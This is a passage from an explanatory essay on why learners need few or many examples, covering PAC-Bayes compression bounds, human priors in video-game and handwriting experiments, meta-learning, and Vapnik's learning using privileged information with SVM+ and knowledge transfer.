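Structural risk minimisation also seemed to lead to the wrong choices. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe later experiments in which test error rose, as expected, as networks became just large enough to fit their training data, but fell again as the networks grew larger still. None of this contradicts the theorems. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a learner without this guarantee may still do well on the distributions found in practice, for reasons the theory does not explain.

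### Newer bounds

One reply is to measure the size of a network's weights instead of counting them. Vapnik's limit for linear rules already works this way, and for linear models the standard training method provably picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights. This approach has worked poorly for deep networks. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), bounds calculated from the weights guarantee nothing for networks with more parameters than examples, and can even get worse as generalisation improves. *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures are fragile and finds that they also respond wrongly to the amount of data.

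Compression has worked better. It uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalise a rule according to the probability that a prior gave it before training. If the prior favours rules with short descriptions, and L is the length of the trained network's description in bits, then with probability 1 − δ:

R ≤ R_emp + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The parameter count does not appear in the formula. To guarantee that the risk is within ten percentage points of the training error, a learner needs about 35 examples for each bit used to describe the learned rule. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 are enough for roughly 1,400 bits. At 32 bits each, the parameters of Zhang and colleagues' network take up 53 million bits, so the bound is useful only if the network can be described in far fewer.

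A network that has memorised random labels cannot have such a short description. If it has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories, its description must contain all the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits. The formula then allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing, which is correct. Unlike the VC dimension, description length can distinguish Zhang and colleagues' two runs.

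*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress of these bounds. The first bound that guaranteed anything for a neural network dates from 2017. By 2022, researchers could guarantee an error of at most 40.9% for a compressed network on ImageNet, which is still weak for a good image classifier, though guessing gives an error of 99.9%.

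The bounds have since been extended to language models with billions of parameters. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a model by recording how it learned instead of listing its parameters. A student model generates candidate texts, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the same starting point and random numbers can recreate the student from the list of selections. The more closely the student agrees with the teacher, the fewer bits each selection takes.

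For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description is about one bit per parameter, or one bit for every 20 tokens of training text. The resulting guarantees are the best so far for models of this size, and they tighten as models grow. Among models that performed equally well, larger ones also had shorter descriptions, which fits the observation that they learn more from the same data. But the guarantees apply to the student, which only imitates a normally trained model, and calculating them takes more than twice the compute of ordinary training.

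Researchers still disagree about how much PAC-Bayes bounds explain. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that they account for the behaviour of neural networks well enough. On this view, a learner can allow a huge set of rules as long as it is biased towards some of them, and neural networks are biased towards simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves out the main step, which is to explain why simple rules fit the data. What counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rules, and the bounds are tight only if rules that are simple in that language happen to fit the data.

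The guarantees still hold despite this objection, because researchers can measure L after training. But the objection does mean that nobody can use the theory to predict, before training, how many examples a network will need for a new problem.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same approach to pretrained models that practise on tasks with checkable answers. The pretrained model serves as the prior, so only the change in its parameters since pretraining has to be described. By the formula above, if a change of 100 bits is enough to add a skill, about 3,600 examples guarantee a gap of at most ten points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

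## Why can people generalise from so little?

A learner with good priors needs fewer examples, so people presumably have good priors for whatever they learn quickly. Researchers have looked for these priors by hiding familiar cues from people and by building human-like assumptions into machines. Even a complete list of people's priors would not explain where the priors came from. People also have an advantage over a machine that receives random examples because they choose what to try next and other people teach them.

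### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on what they already know. They built a game where the player must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a monster. Then they made versions with the same underlying structure that looked or behaved differently. About 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

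| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
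| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because they could no longer guess the order from the pictures. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. In the last version in the table, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The average time may understate the difficulty, since many others gave up.

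People might have taken longer because the altered pictures were harder to look at. To check this, the researchers ran a reinforcement learning program on smaller versions of the game. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference to the program, which had no information about keys or ladders to begin with. It did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns similarly. The results support the idea that people took longer because they could no longer use their priors, although clutter that doesn't affect a program could still confuse a person.

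The lost cues explain only a small part of people's advantage over the program. In a simpler game with a robot and a princess, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 after the researchers replaced the pictures. The program needed about 4 million either way. Removing the cues roughly doubled the number of actions people needed, but the program still needed about 600 times as many.

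The rest of the advantage could come from priors that the experiment left in place or from a better way of learning, but the experiment cannot show which. Players still knew, for example, that games have goals and that progress usually means moving up and to the right. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls. Even they found it extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

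Tests on adults also cannot show whether a prior is innate. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful priors appear earliest. Infants have a basic notion of an object by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. This order is consistent with either an innate basis or a lot of early learning.

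A prior can also be a handicap. When the researchers hid rewards in the empty parts of the robot's world, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that expects objects

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the reverse and gave a program some of the assumptions people seem to make. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that objects of one kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only by touching. It looks for the description of the game that best explains what has happened so far, then uses it to simulate possible moves and plan ahead. If it has not yet seen what happens when two kinds of object touch, it plans how to find out.

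With ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions are possible, and EMPA starts by treating them as equally likely. But 125 observations would be enough to find the right one if each ruled out half of the remaining descriptions, because 2¹²⁵ is about 4 × 10³⁷. EMPA's prior is in the choice of the set of possible descriptions, which excludes nearly everything else that could happen on a screen.

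The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, showing every object as a block of plain colour. They measured efficiency by how many levels a player won and how many actions this took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, sometimes better and sometimes worse. DDQN, an improved version of the Atari-playing program DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA touched deadly objects a handful of times before avoiding them, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

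EMPA had help that people did not. It received a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people had to pick them out on the screen. More importantly, the games' designers had written them in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the right answer was normally among its possible guesses. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work as well for games that fit the language less closely. Their result shows that priors about objects, contact and goals are enough to learn at human speed in games built from these ingredients, but it leaves open how a learner could get such priors for the real world, where nobody supplies the description language.

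### Characters as drawing programs

The same idea works for handwriting. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, treated a character as a small program for drawing it, instead of as a pattern of dark and light pixels. Their model invents a character in four steps:

1. It chooses how many pen strokes the character has.
2. It builds each stroke from short pen movements, taken from a library it has learned from other alphabets.
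3. It chooses where each stroke begins in relation to earlier ones, for instance at the end of the first stroke or partway along it.
4. It draws the character, varying the movements and positions slightly, as a person's hand would, and turns the lines into an image.

The first three steps define the character, and the fourth produces one drawing of it. To learn a new character from one image, the model works backwards and searches for programs that could have produced it. It ranks them by Bayes' rule:

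P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The first factor on the right is high if the program would draw something close to the image. The second is the prior, which is higher for programs whose strokes and combinations of strokes are common in the alphabets the model was trained on. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, the model calculates how likely the program is to produce that image, allowing for the variation in step 4.

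Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. In its one-example test, people and the model chose among 20 characters from the same alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. *The Omniglot challenge* reports that people were wrong about 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%. The model could also draw new examples, and *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that judges typically could not tell its drawings from people's.

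Before the model saw the single example, it had already learned its library and probabilities from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, and the researchers had supplied the idea of pen strokes. However, the model also does well when it learns from a much smaller set of alphabets, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021). Neural networks had long been unable to reach human accuracy on this test without training on many artificially altered copies of the images. Many researchers instead used an easier version, in which the characters come from different alphabets.

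People may not recognise characters this way, even though their error rate is similar. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* considers a simpler explanation, in which the brain already has useful visual features and learns a new category by adjusting only a few connections. But in an experiment on learning new objects from fewer than ten examples, people learned faster than the best networks that worked on this principle. People can also draw varied new members of a category after seeing only one, which is easier to explain if they have learned how to produce such members.

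### Networks that practise learning

In both programs, researchers wrote the main assumptions by hand, which is hard for anything as messy as ordinary language. Meta-learning instead trains a neural network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at new ones of the same sort.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) uses this method to answer an old objection to neural networks. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. Lake and Baroni tested people and a network on an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" might mean three red circles. After 14 examples, 25 people answered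 80.7% of new instructions correctly, including some that combined several operations. The network, which received the examples in its input and did not change its parameters, answered 82.4% correctly.

The network had first trained on 100,000 other invented languages, each with up to 24 instructions, or up to 2.4 million in total, and went through them 50 times. Some of its similarity to people was deliberate, because the training answers included typical human mistakes at about the rate people make them.

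Later tests suggest that the network learned less than this score implies. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained a copy that answered 95.2% of new instructions correctly on the standard test. But 178 of the 200 languages in that test used a combination of rule types that had already occurred during training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% for instructions of two words to 64.5% for eight, the longest used in training, and to 16.3% for nine. The network also almost never gave an answer longer than eight circles. It got every rule that returns one of its inputs wrong. Such rules are about as easy as a rule can be, but none had occurred during training.

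In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that the network gave inconsistent answers even on problems like those it had practised. Lake and Baroni had warned that their method would not carry over to problems unlike the practice ones. Practice gave the network a useful prior, but one much narrower than people seem to have.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning to give a neural network a prior they had chosen beforehand. They used a Bayesian model that favours languages with short definitions to generate thousands of artificial languages, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's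 starting parameters so that the next copy would learn better. On 56 new languages, the resulting network learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian model.

The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the network had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the next word. The prior helped more when data were scarce. It cut perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text. A comment on the work, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations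 do not support the claim that such networks learn English rapidly.

Other critics doubt that the network acquired the intended prior at all. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that it only got a good starting point. When they trained it for longer on a new language, it began to overfit, which a Bayesian learner would normally resist. They also tested it on strings of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, it could predict where strings with up to 38 of each should end, but it predicted the end of longer strings too early. The Bayesian model had learned the rule for any number of letters.

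Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, think the network acquires useful parts, such as a way of counting. They found that training it on one well-chosen language could help as much as training it on 5,000. This is hard to explain if the network absorbs a preference for simple languages from the range of languages it has seen. The finding would also make this kind of head start much easier to provide, but it has so far been shown only for artificial languages.

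None of this shows how people got their priors. McCoy and Griffiths say they use meta-learning as a tool for building models, not as a theory of human development.

### What evolution could have passed on

One common answer is that evolution was our pretraining, so that a newborn resembles a language model that has already processed trillions of tokens. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that the genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries at most two bits. That makes at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, whereas the largest language models take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, so even if the genome did nothing except describe the brain, it would have only one bit for every 25,000 synapses.

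The genome therefore cannot contain a list of trained connections. Patel thinks evolution more likely produced good settings for the learning process, while the equivalent of training the parameters happens during a person's life. He cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who argued on Patel's podcast that the more important product of evolution was the brain's loss functions, the quantities that learning is meant to reduce. Innate rewards such as relief from hunger, social approval and curiosity would guide learning in a similar way. For example, an infant that enjoys looking at faces would soon collect a lot of useful data about people without inheriting any knowledge of particular faces.

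Reinforcement learning offers some evidence that rewards matter. In the experiments of Dubey and colleagues, a standard program did not come close to finishing the smaller game in 10 million steps. A program that was also rewarded for curiosity could finish it, but needed millions of actions. Curiosity helped much more in EMPA, which had prior knowledge of what kinds of facts to look for. A good reward may therefore be only part of the answer, and nobody has yet achieved human sample efficiency by giving a machine human-like rewards.

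The genome could encode a powerful prior despite its small size, because a short description can specify a large, regular structure. The compression bound discussed earlier requires about 35 examples for each bit of the learned rule. If evolution supplied a million useful bits, a six-thousandth of the genome, the bound would require about 35 million fewer examples. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and does not measure how many examples brains need, but it shows that a genome with far too little information to specify a trained brain could still greatly reduce the data needed for learning.

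People may inherit a good prior, which would make the comparison with pretraining partly right, but they don't inherit trained connections. Any such prior must be fairly general, because people quickly learn things that did not exist when their brains evolved, such as driving and programming. Some of their advantage may also come from the brain's size, since larger networks tend to need less data.

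### Choosing examples and having a teacher

People can choose what to try, whereas the theory in the previous section assumes that examples arrive at random. Suppose a potter knows that a glaze starts to crack at some temperature within a 100-degree range, and wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Rules with a single cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, so by the fast rate h/ε, someone who sees results at random temperatures needs about 1/0.01 = 100 of them. If the potter chooses the temperatures, each firing can halve the remaining range, so seven are enough. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, one just below the cut-off and one just above.

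The savings shrink if the glaze sometimes cracks by chance, because the potter then has to repeat firings. They also depend on having sensible possibilities to choose between. Good priors, in turn, may be of little use without good choices about what to try. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with largely random exploration, it failed about as often as DDQN, even though it kept its assumptions about objects. In many of the games, a player has to do several things in the right order before finding out how to win, and random actions rarely achieve this.

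These experiments provide less evidence about teaching. Tsividis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned video games more efficiently by watching an experienced player or reading instructions than by playing alone. But a 2011 study by Bonawitz and colleagues, which Dubey and colleagues cite, found that instruction limited children's spontaneous exploration and discovery.

Vapnik emphasises the teacher because a good explanation can do more than any choice of examples. Suppose that at most one of 999 keys opens a door, which makes 1,000 possible rules, including the rule that no key works. If a key works, a teacher can show it in one demonstration, but if none does, a teacher who can only give examples has to show all 999 failing. Cases like this disappointed Vapnik and Chervonenkis in their first work on teaching. A teacher who can also explain just has to say that the lock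 is jammed.

With two possible labels, each label gives the learner at most one bit of information, whereas an explanation can rule out most of the admissible set at once. An ideal teacher could also turn the slow rate into the fast one, so that the learner in the earlier example of straight lines would need only a hundredth as many examples.

But teaching cannot be the whole explanation for human learning. Nobody taught the players in either set of video games how the games worked, yet most learned them within minutes. A teacher's explanation also depends on what the student already knows, since "the lock is jammed" means nothing to someone who does not know what a lock is. Machines usually lack that background, so Vapnik needed a way to give them explanations in a form they could use, which he called learning using privileged information.

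## How can a teacher's explanations replace examples?

Vapnik's proposal gives the learner three things for each training example instead of two. In learning using privileged information, or LUPI, the training data are triplets

(x₁, x₁*, y₁), …, (x_n, x_n*, y_n),

where x describes the example, y is its label and x* is whatever the teacher adds. The task is the same as before, to find a rule f(x) that makes few mistakes on new cases. The finished rule receives only x. The information in x* is "privileged" because it is available in training but not when somebody uses the rule.

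Vapnik and Izmailov give the example of a program that has to decide during an operation whether a biopsy image shows cancer, when there is no time to consult a pathologist. For earlier patients, the hospital has both the image and a pathologist's report, with phrases such as "aggressive proliferation of cells of type A among cells of type B". Here x is the pixels and x* is the report. In another example, the task is to predict before an operation how the patient will be doing three weeks after it. The records of earlier patients also show complications during surgery and symptoms in the first two weeks after it, which can all serve as x*. Although a pathologist has to write the biopsy reports, the surgical records exist anyway, so the "teacher" need not be a person.

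Vashist and Vapnik (2009) write in *A new learning paradigm* that the idea first appeared as "learning using hidden information" in an afterword to one of Vapnik's books. The afterword also proposed extending the support vector machine to implement it.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine starts from a linear rule, f(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The boundary between the classes is where f(x) = 0. If one boundary separates the training examples without mistakes, many others usually do too. The support vector machine uses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples.

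To find the widest margin, the machine scales w and b so that f is +1 or −1 at the nearest examples. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the machine minimises ‖w‖² while keeping yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

Suppose two healthy patients score 1 and 2 on a blood test and two sick ones score 4 and 5. The best boundary is at 3, where f(x) = x − 3 changes sign. It would stay there if the patient at 1 scored lower or the patient at 5 scored higher, so only the patients at 2 and 4, called the support vectors, determine it. Cortes and Vapnik recount in *Support vector networks* that when the classes separate perfectly, the expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. If about 30 support vectors are expected among 1,000 examples, the expected error is at most about 3%.

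The earlier limit for linear rules implies that a wide margin also keeps the VC dimension low, no matter how many inputs there are. In *Universal Learning Technology*, Vapnik uses this to justify giving the machine far more inputs than the original data contain.

Real classes usually overlap. Suppose a fifth patient is sick but scores only 2.5. The machine deals with such cases by giving each example a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short of the margin. It then minimises

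‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

while keeping yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. The constant C sets the price of slack. An example with a slack of 0 lies on the correct side and outside the margin, and one with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side of the boundary.

If the boundary stays at 3, the fifth patient has f(2.5) = −0.5 and needs a slack of 1.5, so the total is 1 + 1.5C. A boundary at 2.25 would classify all five patients correctly, but the margin would shrink to 0.25 and ‖w‖² would rise to 16. With C = 1, the totals are 2.5 and 16, so keeping the wide margin and accepting one mistake is better.

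Straight boundaries are too simple for many problems, such as recognizing digits from their pixels. The machine therefore works with a larger set of inputs derived from the original ones, such as all products of two pixels. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs but 307,720 such products. The machine never has to calculate these products, because it can find and apply the boundary using only the inner product of pairs of examples, which it gets by multiplying their inputs one by one and adding up the results. A function called a kernel gives the inner product for the larger set directly from the original inputs. For products of two inputs, the kernel is K(x, x′) = (x·x′)². With x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1), the ordinary inner product is 5, so the kernel gives 25. Calculating the products (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) for each example and taking their inner product gives the same result, 9 + 12 + 4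 = 25.

The finished rule has the form f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. The kernel K measures how similar the new case x is to the training example xᵢ, and αᵢ is that example's influence, which is zero for most examples.

### What an oracle could save

When a learner chooses from a set of rules of VC dimension h using n examples, its excess error shrinks like h/n if some rule is perfect and like √(h/n) if none is. Vapnik and Izmailov tried to explain this difference for support vector machines. When the classes separate perfectly, the machine only has to estimate the weights from the n examples. When they overlap, it also has to estimate a slack for each example, so it always has more unknowns than examples. They guessed that this causes the slower rate. The guess is rather loose, because in VC theory the number of parameters need not determine how many examples a learner needs, but it led to a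 useful thought experiment.

Suppose an oracle knows the best rule and gives the learner the slack ξᵢ⁰ that this rule needs for each training example. The machine then minimises ‖w‖² while keeping

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰

and has only the weights left to estimate. Vapnik and Izmailov show that the excess error now shrinks like h/n, even though no rule is perfect.

The best rule satisfies all these constraints, so the learner can reject any rule that breaks one. With the oracle, the learner knows at once that the best rule gets the patient who scored 2.5 wrong. Otherwise, this patient would be a reason to move the boundary, and it might take many more patients to show that this one was an exception.

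Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that a learner with the oracle needs 320 examples instead of 100,000, because √100,000 is about 316. This estimate leaves out all constants and takes the VC dimension, h, to be 1. In general, m examples with the oracle match n without it when h/m = √(h/n), which gives m = √(hn). With a VC dimension of 1,000, the oracle would reduce 100,000 examples to 10,000. The reduction is smaller for the rich sets of rules that images require.

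The oracle also nearly gives away the answer. Any slack above zero reveals the exact value of the best rule at that example. For instance, a slack of 1.5 for the sick patient at 2.5 means that f(2.5) = −0.5. A linear rule with N inputs has N + 1 unknowns, so N + 1 such values are normally enough to calculate the rule, which means three examples for a straight line in a plane. The oracle therefore shows how many examples a perfect teacher could save, which is far more than anyone should expect from a real one.

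### Estimating slack from explanations

A pathologist does not know the slacks but may indicate which images are difficult. A report that mentions "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin" suggests a doubtful case, on which the learner should perhaps not insist. Vapnik's extension of the support vector machine, SVM+, uses this by calculating the slack from the explanation, as w*·xᵢ* + b*. In the version given by Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, it minimises

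½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·xᵢ* + b*)

while keeping, for every example,

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + b*) and w*·xᵢ* + b* ≥ 0.

The term ½‖w‖² favours a wide margin, as before. The sum multiplied by C is the total slack. The term with γ is new and keeps the slack function simple, so that the machine cannot choose each example's slack freely. If the teacher describes each example with 20 numbers, the machine estimates 21 numbers for the slack function instead of n separate slacks. Two images with similar reports must have similar slacks. After training, the program no longer needs the slack function and keeps only w and b.

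Gavrilov (2012) points out in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the method, that as γ approaches zero, SVM+ can behave like an ordinary support vector machine, without using the explanations. In principle, a bad teacher therefore does no harm, but someone has to choose γ well, along with a kernel for the explanations. SVM+ has four such settings, compared with two for the ordinary machine, and choosing them also takes examples.

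### When explanations speed up learning

Replacing the oracle with a teacher does not guarantee the fast rate, because the machine must now learn the slack function too, and this may be slow. Pechyony and Vapnik worked out sufficient conditions for the fast rate in a simplified version of SVM+. The most demanding is that some admissible slack function must match the losses of the best rule on every possible example. In the biopsy case, the reports would have to show exactly which images the best pixel rule gets wrong, but the images that pathologists find difficult may not be the ones that are difficult for a rule based on pixels. If this condition fails, the machine may still learn quickly, but it may end up with a rule worse than the best one. The other main condition is that the machine must be able to learn the rule and the slack function together at the fast rate.

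They also constructed a case in which explanations provably help. It has only four possible examples and two rules that are almost equally good. An ordinary learner has to tell the rules apart by counting mistakes. If one rule is wrong on 23% of cases and the other on 26%, its guarantee improves at the slow rate until the learner has seen about 560 examples. With error rates of 24.8% and 25.1%, this number rises to about 56,000.

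The teacher describes the four examples in a way that separates the two rules. One of the available slack functions covers exactly the mistakes of the better rule, which are 23% of cases. Any slack function that covers all the mistakes of the worse rule must cover at least half of all cases. The difference between the rules thus grows from three percentage points to 27, and the fast rate applies from 12 examples on, however close the two rules are. But Pechyony and Vapnik designed these descriptions knowing which rule was better. They left open when SVM+ itself is provably better than an ordinary support vector machine.

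Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in this analysis. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the VC dimensions of the ordinary rules and the slack functions. Sharoni and Sabato constructed two sets, each with a VC dimension of d, whose combination has a VC dimension of 3d. In the two-label case they studied, they proved that the combined dimension is at most about 14 times the sum (plus one), so the error seems to affect the constants and not the rate.

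Sharoni and Sabato also found a more serious limit. The worst-case guarantee can be better than that for ordinary learning only if the VC dimension of the slack functions is at most about 2.25 times that of the ordinary rules. For example, linear rules on an image of 100 × 100 pixels have a VC dimension of 10,001, so the slack functions can have a VC dimension of at most about 22,500. Linear functions of a pathologist's scores on 20 scales are well within this limit, with a VC dimension of 21, but linear functions of a sharper, million-pixel image of the same tissue far exceed it. This fits Vapnik's view that a good teacher uses a small, specialised language. Sharoni and Sabato stress that they analysed only the worst case and one method, and that explanations might still help by making the best rule easier to compute.

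### One number per example

SVM+ also makes little use of what an explanation contains. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, compared it with a weighted support vector machine, which gives each example its own penalty for slack, so that some mistakes count more than others. They proved that the weighted machine, with suitable weights, can reproduce any SVM+ solution and can also reach solutions that SVM+ cannot.

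The finished SVM+ rule depends on the training examples only through their influences αᵢ. The weighted machine arrives at the same rule if the penalty for slack on each example is set equal to its αᵢ. A pathologist's report of several sentences therefore affects the result only through one number, the importance given to the image, and the report's descriptions of cells and how they spread do not become part of the rule.

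Finding good weights is still a problem, and a teacher might help when examples are scarce. Lapin and colleagues also learned weights for handwritten digits without any explanations, and their machine did better than SVM+. But they needed a large additional set of labelled images to choose the weights, so their method did not let the machine learn from fewer examples.

Work on photographs also suggests that SVM+ mainly conveys how difficult each example is. In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) found that lists of an object's attributes, boxes drawn around objects and image tags could improve classification when used as privileged information. They interpret their methods as learning which images are easy or hard, and using this to train a better classifier.

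### Transferring what the teacher knows

In 2015, Vapnik and Izmailov described another mechanism, knowledge transfer, which uses the content of the explanations:

1. Train a rule that predicts the label from the teacher's descriptions x*.
2. Break this rule into a few components, each of them a function of x*.
3. For each component, learn to predict its value from x.
4. Use the predicted values as new inputs for classifying cases for which there is no description.

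For biopsies, one component might be a score for how aggressively the abnormal cells are spreading. A program would learn to estimate that score from the pixels, then use its estimate to decide whether the image shows cancer.

This could reduce the number of examples needed for two reasons. The language of pathology is made for describing disease, whereas pixels can represent anything, so a much smaller set of rules should be enough in the first step. Each component should also be simpler than the whole rule, so it should be easier to learn from the same examples. If the teacher's rule is linear, however, its only component is its own output, and predicting that from pixels is in general as hard as the original problem. Vapnik and Izmailov therefore expect no improvement in this case.

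What the learner can gain also depends on how x* relates to x. A pathologist writes the report from the image, so a program could in principle recover everything in it from the pixels. But if a patient's earlier records contain no sign of a complication that later occurs during surgery, the best possible prediction is an average over similar patients.

The predictions also require data. *Detection under Privileged Information* (2016) describes a later version of the method, in which a program predicts each privileged feature from a selected group of ordinary ones. The paper notes that the size and completeness of the training data limit the accuracy of these predictions, and advises measuring their quality before relying on them.

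### The experiments

The most detailed results for SVM+ concern proteins, which are chains of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists group proteins into superfamilies by evolutionary relationship. Finding a protein's amino acid sequence is much easier than working out its shape, so the task was to distinguish two superfamilies using sequences, with the shapes as privileged information.

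Vapnik, in *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, summarises results for 77 pairs of superfamilies. SVM+ made no difference for 11 pairs. For 39, about half, it reduced the error rate by a factor of 1.6 or more, and for nine of those by a factor of at least five. He lists error rates for 30 pairs. On average, the ordinary machine was wrong 20.1% of the time and SVM+ 12.4%. A machine that could also use the shape when classifying new proteins was wrong only 1.3% of the time, so SVM+ achieved about 40% of the reduction in error that was possible with the shapes. Results varied widely between pairs. For one, the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%, and for another it stayed at 36.2%, although using the shapes during classification would have reduced it to zero.

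These shapes are unusually good explanations because, according to Gavrilov, experts use them to define the groups. In this case, the privileged information practically contains the label.

In the time series experiment, the data came from the Mackey-Glass equation, which generates irregular fluctuations. The learner saw the last four values and had to predict whether the series would be higher or lower at a given later moment. During training, it also received privileged information: two values from just before that moment and two from just after it. The missing value can be estimated from these surrounding values by simple interpolation, but the finished rule has to make its prediction from past values alone.

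The best-known experiment used handwritten 5s and 8s, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels to make them harder to tell apart. An expert, N. Pavlovitch, wrote a poetic description of each training image. One set of descriptions portrayed digits as people: "A young man is energetic and seriously absorbed in his career." The researchers then converted the descriptions into 21 scores for qualities such as aggressiveness, stability and how far the digit tilts to the right. Pechyony and Vapnik report that privileged information had a clear advantage in all three areas. The digit result is the most surprising because the descriptions seem to have little to do with the task, though some of the scores, including the tilt and whether the figure seems to have two parts, describe the digit's shape fairly directly. The shapes differ in that an 8 has two closed loops and a 5 has none.

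Vapnik and Izmailov tested knowledge transfer on aerial video, where the task was to decide whether a picture of terrain contained a target. A low-resolution, wide-angle camera supplied 15 features. A high-resolution camera, available only in training, supplied 116 more. The program learned to predict each of the 116 features from the 15, then trained a support vector machine on the original and predicted features. The researchers repeated this with 50 random training sets at each of five sizes, from 64 to 192 pictures.

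With 192 pictures, knowledge transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between a machine that used only the wide-angle features and one that used the high-resolution ones. At best, the error rate with transfer was still twice the high-resolution machine's. If both figures refer to the largest training set, transfer reduced the wide-angle machine's mistakes by slightly more than half.

The benefit grew with the number of training pictures. This makes sense, because the program had to learn to predict 116 features before it could use them, but it is a drawback in a method meant for learners with few examples. The comparison also lacked a control for the effect of adding 116 calculated inputs, which changes the machine whether or not they carry any information from the better camera.

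### Do the gains come from the explanations?

Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) asked in the subtitle of *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* whether it is really the privileged information that helps. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found SVM+ gave the same results as an ordinary support vector machine when the privileged information was randomly generated features. Random features explain nothing, so this result alone does not show whether real explanations help.

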